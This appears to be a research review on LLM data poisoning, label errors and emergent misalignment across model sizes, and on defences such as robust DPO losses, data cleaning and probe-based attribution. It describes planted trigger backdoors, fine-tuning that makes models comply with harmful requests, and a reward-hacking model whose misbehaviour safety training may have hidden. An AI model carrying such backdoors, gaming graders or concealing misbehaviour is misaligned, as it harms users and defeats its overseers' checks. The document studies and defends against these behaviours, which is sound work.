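Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few to create the backdoor. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is a much larger share of the smallest model's training data than of the largest model's.

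| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of training data that had to be poisoned to create a backdoor was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. But the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models learn a pattern from fewer examples.

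Larger models also trained for more steps and on more text. The researchers partly controlled for this by training the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data as well, which made little difference. The clean text apparently did little to dilute the backdoor. The paper's main text gives no learning rates for these runs.

If the effect depends on the number of bad documents rather than their share of the dataset, a labeller with a constant error rate becomes more dangerous as datasets grow. A labeller that missed 250 bad documents in the smallest dataset would miss about 5,400 in the largest.

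But honest labelling mistakes would rarely be as uniform as the planted documents, and producing gibberish is not a change in values. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of bad examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not compare models of different sizes in this part of the study.

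### Small shares of harmful fine-tuning data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, all on datasets of 5,000 examples. Between 0% and 2% of the examples were harmful, so no model saw more than 100 different harmful examples. Every model trained for five passes with the same batch size and learning rate.

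The harmful examples were answers that complied with harmful requests, politically biased answers, or code with a security flaw that depended on a cue in the prompt. The biased answers represented the case of an honest developer who selects news articles imperfectly, so they are the closest of the three to a systematic labelling error.

An AI judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much each score rose during training. They then estimated the effect of size, allowing for the share of harmful data and for differences between model series. The table converts their estimates into the extra rise for a model ten times as large, assuming they used natural logarithms.

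| Harmful examples | Extra rise in score for a model ten times as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Politically biased answers | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code after a cue | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data, although the result for code could be due to chance. In the Gemma 2 series, however, larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues note that the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust.

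The study is well controlled, but it may overstate the effect of size. The judge gave higher scores to answers to harmful requests when they were specific and convincing as well as compliant, so a large model could outscore a small one that was equally willing to help. The study also used one learning rate for every model. Developers usually train larger models at lower rates, so the shared rate may have been relatively high for them.

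Earlier results were less consistent. In an experiment described by Bowen and colleagues, another team trained models to classify negative texts as positive. The smallest model, with 770 million parameters, misclassified them 40% of the time, and models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters did so nearly every time. In its other experiment, the team tried to make models perform badly on new tasks, and the largest model was the least affected.

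### Emergent misalignment in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether model size affects emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separately on secure code. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as power and deception, three times each, and an AI judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the score was after insecure code than after secure code, for two training runs of selected models.

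| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
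| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect in both runs. GPT-4o, which an outside estimate puts at 200 billion parameters, scored 2.38 points lower. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation depends heavily on the few largest models and may partly reflect differences between families. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, for example, behaved quite differently. The size figures also count all parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B use only some of them for each token.

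Emergent misalignment does not require a minimum model size in general, though it might when models are trained on insecure code. Some researchers suggest that there may be such a minimum, with consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, though some test sentences were close to the training topic. The correlation with model size was even stronger, at 0.90. Kaczér and colleagues also misaligned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on bad advice.

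Schreiber and Goldstein summarise conflicting results from other teams on smaller models. One team trained Qwen3 models on medical data and found misalignment rates of about 42% at 32 billion parameters and 0–9% at 8 billion. Another compared models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found slightly less misalignment in the larger ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The main study used the same 5,400 examples and about 40 training steps for every model, but it set the learning rate separately for each. This matters because cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment, while the model kept nearly all of its skill at the training task.

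The fixed number of steps may also make small models look more tolerant than they are. In the runs where misalignment eventually appeared, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8, Llama-3.1-70B up to step 28 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model up to step 32. Some smaller models might therefore have become misaligned with more training. The choice of data could matter too, because Paulo and colleagues found that the most damaging examples differ between models.

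### Can both expectations be right?

The results are mostly compatible if larger models handle random errors well but learn consistent errors quickly. But the evidence that tolerance of random errors grows with size is weak. Burns's experiment with random flips used a single model's representation, so it did not compare sizes. Im and Li's larger Llama tolerated flipped preferences better than their smaller one, but the two came from different generations. Leakage under gradient masking also fell as models grew, but only in very small models.

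Larger students copied fewer of a weak teacher's mistakes, even though those mistakes are systematic. This may be because the training data also includes correct labels on similar questions, and the student has often learned the right answer in pretraining. A backdoor lacks this kind of contrary evidence, since no clean document shows ordinary text after the trigger.

Larger models could tolerate real labelling errors better or worse than smaller ones. The financial-advice labeller, for example, approves all unsafe advice on one topic, so no correct label contradicts the mistake. A larger model might have learned in pretraining that this advice is harmful, which could limit the effect of the wrong labels, or it might learn the labeller's exception sooner. None of the experiments described here tests which effect is stronger.

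The poisoning studies look for a specific bad behaviour, whereas PGR is based on average accuracy, which can hide mistakes confined to one kind of content. A larger model could therefore recover most of the performance gap and still learn harmful behaviour on one kind of content.

| Study | Source of error | Largest model | What else changed with size | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Small model's mistakes | GPT-4 | Ceiling accuracy | Recovered more on language tasks, less on chess |
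| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | GPT-2's mistakes | 8 billion parameters | Llama version | Recovered more |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Planted trigger | 13 billion parameters | Amount of clean data, training steps | Needed the same number of bad documents |
| Bowen and colleagues | Up to 2% harmful examples | 72 billion parameters | Nothing in the data or training settings | Learned more bad behaviour, except Gemma 2 |
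| Schreiber and Goldstein | Entirely insecure code | 671 billion parameters | Learning rate | Became more misaligned |

The two fine-tuning studies handled the learning rate in opposite ways, yet both found larger models more susceptible, so the learning rate is less likely to explain the trend. But Schreiber and Goldstein trained only on bad examples, so their result shows how strongly models react to bad data but not how much of it they can tolerate in a mixed dataset.

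GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are all much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The difference in size is hard to state because the developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts.

The pretraining result has to be extrapolated the furthest. The largest model tested had about a fiftieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 and was trained on 260 billion tokens, compared with 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Nano. If 250 documents were still enough at 25 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0000017% of the data.

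## Ways to make training tolerate more errors

The main ways to make training tolerate more wrong labels are to correct the training loss, clean the data, or limit the damage from the remaining errors. Developers can use these methods with models of any size, and they cannot count on a larger model to ignore wrong labels.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Robust DPO applies to preference pairs the correction that Natarajan and colleagues devised for classifiers. It needs an estimate of the flip rate, ε. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, give the loss as

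$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $L(A,B)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for treating answer $A$ as better than $B$. Write $L_+$ for the ordinary loss under the correct label and $L_-$ for the loss under the reversed one. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels are correct, so the average robust loss is

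$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,[(1-\varepsilon)L_+ - \varepsilon L_-] + \varepsilon\,[(1-\varepsilon)L_- - \varepsilon L_+]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L_+$$

The $L_-$ terms cancel, and what remains is the loss that perfect labels would have given.

Robust DPO's correction also adds random variation to training. At the start of training, it pushes each pair's margin by $0.5/(1-2\varepsilon)$ instead of 0.5, which is 0.83 at 20% flips, 2.5 at 40% and 5 at 45%. The average push is still 0.5 because flipped pairs push in the opposite direction and partly cancel the correct ones. At 40% flips, the mean squared push is 25 times its clean value, the same factor by which flips at that rate increase the amount of data needed. The correction therefore removes the bias but doesn't reduce the need for data.

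Label smoothing uses a similar formula but adds the second term instead of subtracting it, and does not divide by $1-2\varepsilon$. This keeps the model from becoming very confident about any single pair, which limits memorisation. But it increases the bias, because training behaves as if the flip rate were $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 32% when the true rate is 20% and 48% when it is 40%.

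Symmetric losses do not need to know the flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues use losses for which $\ell(h)+\ell(-h)$ is always the same constant, $K$. With a share ε of labels reversed, the average loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon K$$

so flips shrink the loss and shift it by a constant, but leave its minimum in the same place. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{h})$, whose push fades when the model strongly disagrees with a label. This protects against reversed pairs, but it also slows learning from correct pairs that the model ranks very badly.

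Wang and colleagues, in their work on noisy preferences, propose unbiased DPO (UDPO), with the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{h}+a}{e^{h}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the assumed flip rate. Setting it too high does not bias the result, whereas robust DPO subtracts too much if its estimate is too high. The proof also covers error rates that vary with content, as long as $\hat\varepsilon$ is at least as high as the highest of them and below 50%. The method therefore cannot help with a topic on which the labeller reverses 60% of pairs.

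The table compares percentage win rates for 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained on HH-RLHF. Only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Loss | What it needs | Wang and colleagues, three passes: 20% flips | 40% flips | Nishimori and colleagues, one pass: 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | 80.4 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Label smoothing | Flip rate | 80.2 | 70.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
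| Robust DPO | Flip rate | 89.3 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid loss | Nothing | | | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| UDPO | Upper limit on flip rate | 90.4 | 85.6 | | |

At 40% flips, robust DPO gained almost 15 points in Wang and colleagues' study but nothing in Nishimori and colleagues', even though the latter gave it the true rate of added flips. The number of training passes may explain the difference. When training begins, every margin is zero, and the robust loss has a larger gradient than ordinary DPO but in exactly the same direction. Common optimisers largely cancel this difference in scale, so the two losses train the model differently only once the margins have grown. Margins had more time to grow in Wang and colleagues' three passes than in Nishimori and colleagues' single pass. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best settings for each method, which may have helped.

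With other data, robust DPO can be worse than no correction. Kong and colleagues trained phi-2, a small model, on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. At every flip rate from 10% to 40%, robust DPO ranked fewer test pairs correctly than ordinary DPO. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, used four public preference datasets without adding flips, and robust DPO earned a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four. Nobody knows the true error rate of such data, and the errors are unlikely to be random.

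A test with systematic errors supports this worry. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. In some runs they flipped pairs at random, and in others they chose which pairs to flip by length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. The table shows the percentage of test pairs the model ranked correctly. Dr.DPO is a loss that gives less weight to pairs the model fits badly.

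| Loss | 20% random flips | 40% random flips | 20% flips by length | 40% flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.9 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 64.2 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 64.9 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 52.0 |

Dr.DPO improved results when labels were flipped at random but worsened them when the flips were systematic. The systematic flips favored short answers, a preference that is easy to learn, so the wrong pairs probably soon fit well and gained weight while the correct pairs lost it. Cho and colleagues' own method nudges the model in the direction that most reduces its average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. It did better at an error rate of 20%, but at 40% it was no better than ordinary DPO. In a separate run with 20% random flips, only 30% of the pairs it gave the least weight had reversed labels.

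### Removing or reversing suspect pairs

Cleaning the data before training avoids the need for a special loss, but it requires identifying the wrong labels. Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods remove suspect pairs, and others reverse their labels. Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the preferred answers, trained it with DPO on the pairs, and scored its output with a separate reward model. The results below are average rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the uncleaned data gave 6.3.

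| Pairs treated as suspect | Reward after removing them | Reward after reversing them |
|---|---|---|
| Label disputed by GPT-4o | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Label disputed by most of six reward models | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Label disputed by all six | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Smallest gap according to reward models trained on the same data | 6.5 | 6.1 |

Removing pairs gave a higher reward than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons across the four datasets. The most reliable method was to remove pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores of most reward models. It raised the reward on all four datasets, and with four other base models on PKU-SafeRLHF.

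In the third row, removing only the pairs whose labels all six reward models contradict cut the reward almost in half, even though those labels should be the most likely to be wrong. Yeh and Li do not explain this. An unstable training run may have caused it, and could also have caused the fall to 3.2 after reversal, so single figures in the table may be unreliable. The reward model used for scoring may also have similar preferences to the six that chose the pairs, although GPT-4o judged the model trained on the majority-cleaned data at least as good as the original in 77% of comparisons.

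Still, reversing flagged pairs should be riskier than deleting them, because a mistake does more damage. If a correctly labelled pair counts as +1, a reversed one as −1 and a deleted one as 0, then deleting a correct pair lowers the total by one point and reversing it lowers the total by two. If a detector flags 1,000 pairs and only 400 are really wrong, the total for those pairs is +200 if they are left alone, 0 if they are deleted and −200 if they are reversed.

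Deletion works best in practice, although by this count it is never the best choice. The count favours reversing the flagged labels if most are wrong and leaving them alone if most are right, but some pairs are bad in either order. In PKU-SafeRLHF both answers may be harmful, and Yeh and Li's first training stage has the model imitate whichever one the label favours. Among flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague prompts with generic or invented answers, which changing the label could not fix. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reached a compatible result with a different mix of preference data. Removing pairs in the wrong order helped, but filtering for the quality of the prompts and answers helped more.

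Reversing suspect labels works well when the errors are reversed labels. Kong and colleagues train a helper model on a few verified pairs, then subtract its perplexity (how poorly it predicts a text) on each rejected answer from its perplexity on the chosen one. The differences form two overlapping bell curves, and the method reverses pairs above the point where the curves cross. It then retrains the helper on the clearest cases and repeats the process. With 40% of labels flipped at random, Llama2-7B ranked 95% of test pairs correctly with this method, compared with 53% after ordinary DPO. The flips were artificial, so every error was one that reversal could fix.

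Cleaning can also discard useful data. When Yeh and Li removed between 10% and 40% of UltraFeedback according to reward gaps, the average reward fell a little further each time they removed more. UltraFeedback appears to have fewer label errors than HH-RLHF, so there would be less to gain from cleaning it.

### Limiting how far harm spreads

Some methods accept that bad examples will get through and try to stop them from changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues tested several on models fine-tuned entirely on insecure code or bad advice. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

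$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty requires an original model that the developer trusts.

Another method mixes in good examples, chosen for how differently aligned and misaligned models react to them. If $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an example and $L_{\text{al}}$ is the loss of the aligned one, the example's score is essentially

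$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}}$$

High-scoring answers are natural for the aligned model but not for the misaligned ones, so a model cannot fit them well by turning malicious. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out.

| Method | Broad misalignment | Bad behaviour on the training topic | Main weakness |
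|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drift | Prevented | Mostly prevented | Blocks useful tasks that differ from the model's old habits |
| Training prompt that tells the model to be evil | Prevented, less well in a 7-billion-parameter model | Partly prevented | Can stop reinforcement learning from working |
| Random good data | Reduced | Remains | More incoherent answers |
| Selected good data | Prevented | Remains | Needs deliberately misaligned models |

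Kaczér and colleagues rate selected good data as the best method overall, partly because it lets a model learn a narrow bad task. They are thinking of companies that fine-tune models for customers, some of whom may have legitimate reasons for such a task. A developer with accidental label errors wants the model not to learn from them. If the training data includes some bad medical advice, good data from elsewhere will probably not stop the model from repeating it. The penalty for drift would stop it, but would also limit some of what the model can learn.

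A stronger pull towards the original model does not always help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with flipped preference pairs, raising DPO's $\beta$ brought no benefit. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment still spreads after a little further training without the penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Removing misalignment or hiding it

Fine-tuning on good data after the bad data can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though the paper reports 120), the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

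So few examples probably didn't erase what 6,000 had taught. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, while data from the same field does more to reverse the original training. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

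Safety training may also have hidden the misbehaviour of Anthropic's reward-hacking model rather than removed it, since the training fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not in some agentic tasks. Evaluators should therefore test a retrained model on prompts that resemble the original bad data, because it could score well on the standard questions in either case.

### Filtering real post-training data

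Most of the experiments above used errors that researchers had planted, but Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found a harmful effect in the real preference data used to train OLMo 2 7B, an open model. If the user added harmless formatting instructions, the model complied after DPO with some dangerous requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes the method in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The method uses probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to find the training pairs responsible for a behaviour.

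Removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced this compliance by 63%, and reversing their labels reduced it by 78%. Reversal worked better than removal here, unlike in most of Yeh and Li's comparisons, probably because the ranking found pairs whose labels did favour the harmful behaviour, so reversing them would train the model against it. The method also outperformed AI judges and gradient-based attribution at less than a tenth of their cost.

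The problem affects more than one model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on two other public datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests. Dolci has about 260,000 pairs, and its creators were trying to build good models.

Filtering fine-tuning data has been less successful. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used AI raters, probes and gradient-based methods to look for the examples behind behaviors that OLMo learns in supervised fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviors, removing the identified examples had no more effect than removing random ones, though refusal was an exception.

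The contrast may come from how the model learns each behaviour from the data. A preference pair isolates a difference between two answers, so a small group of pairs can strongly shift the model in one direction. A habit of tone or format may be present in almost every fine-tuning example, in which case the model can still learn it after some examples are removed. Safety errors could affect the model in either way. Open compliance with dangerous requests is probably easier to trace to particular examples than a general readiness to flatter.

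### Where to spend a checking budget

A developer who can pay experts to check a few thousand labels should choose which ones based on how common harmful items are. The filter described at the start misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. In a fine-tuning set where half the raw items are harmful, checking 1,000 accepted items at random would find about 95 missed harms, while checking 1,000 rejected items would find about 53 false alarms. In web text where 1% of documents are harmful, checking 1,000 accepted documents would find about one missed harm. Most of the money spent checking accepted web pages one by one would be wasted, and lowering the filter's cut-off for rejecting pages would remove more harmful ones.

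In supervised fine-tuning, harmful answers mislabeled as safe deserve priority because the model imitates every accepted answer. Harmless requests mislabeled as harmful deserve more attention if the developer trains the model to refuse flagged requests, especially when the harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

When errors are random, only a few labels need to be checked. In Kong and colleagues' experiment with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 81% with 10 verified pairs, 94% with 30, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. Checking a random sample of 500 pairs would also estimate a flip rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is close enough for a loss that tolerates overestimates, such as UDPO.

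Most of the budget should therefore go to finding systematic errors, which corrected losses handle badly. This means sampling each topic separately. If a tenth of the accepted answers on a topic are harmful, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Covering 50 topics this way takes 1,450 checks. Finding a systematic error helps far more than correcting one label, because the developer can change the instructions or the classifier and relabel the whole topic. A sample of 1,450 drawn from all topics together could easily contain too few items on a rare topic to reveal the problem.

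Once tests have revealed a bad behaviour, probes or the influence scores that Paulo and colleagues used can rank training examples by how likely they are to have caused it. Before then, it makes sense to check clear-cut safety pairs first, because in the *SAFER* experiment reversing a selected 5% of pairs did far more damage than reversing a random 5%. Experts who concentrate on close calls may spend most of their time on labels that matter little.

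Wang and colleagues at OpenAI advise developers to first verify the data used near the end of training. They found that 140 good examples can mask the effect of 6,000 bad ones, which suggests that a small batch of bad examples might also undo earlier good training. Late datasets are also smaller, so the same number of checks covers a larger share of the data.

Reinforcement learning needs a different schedule of checks, because the model writes the answers during training. Checking 1,000 rewarded answers before training would miss any trick for fooling the grader that the model has yet to discover. Checking 100 at each of ten points during the run takes the same effort and gives the developer a chance to repair the grader before the trick becomes common.
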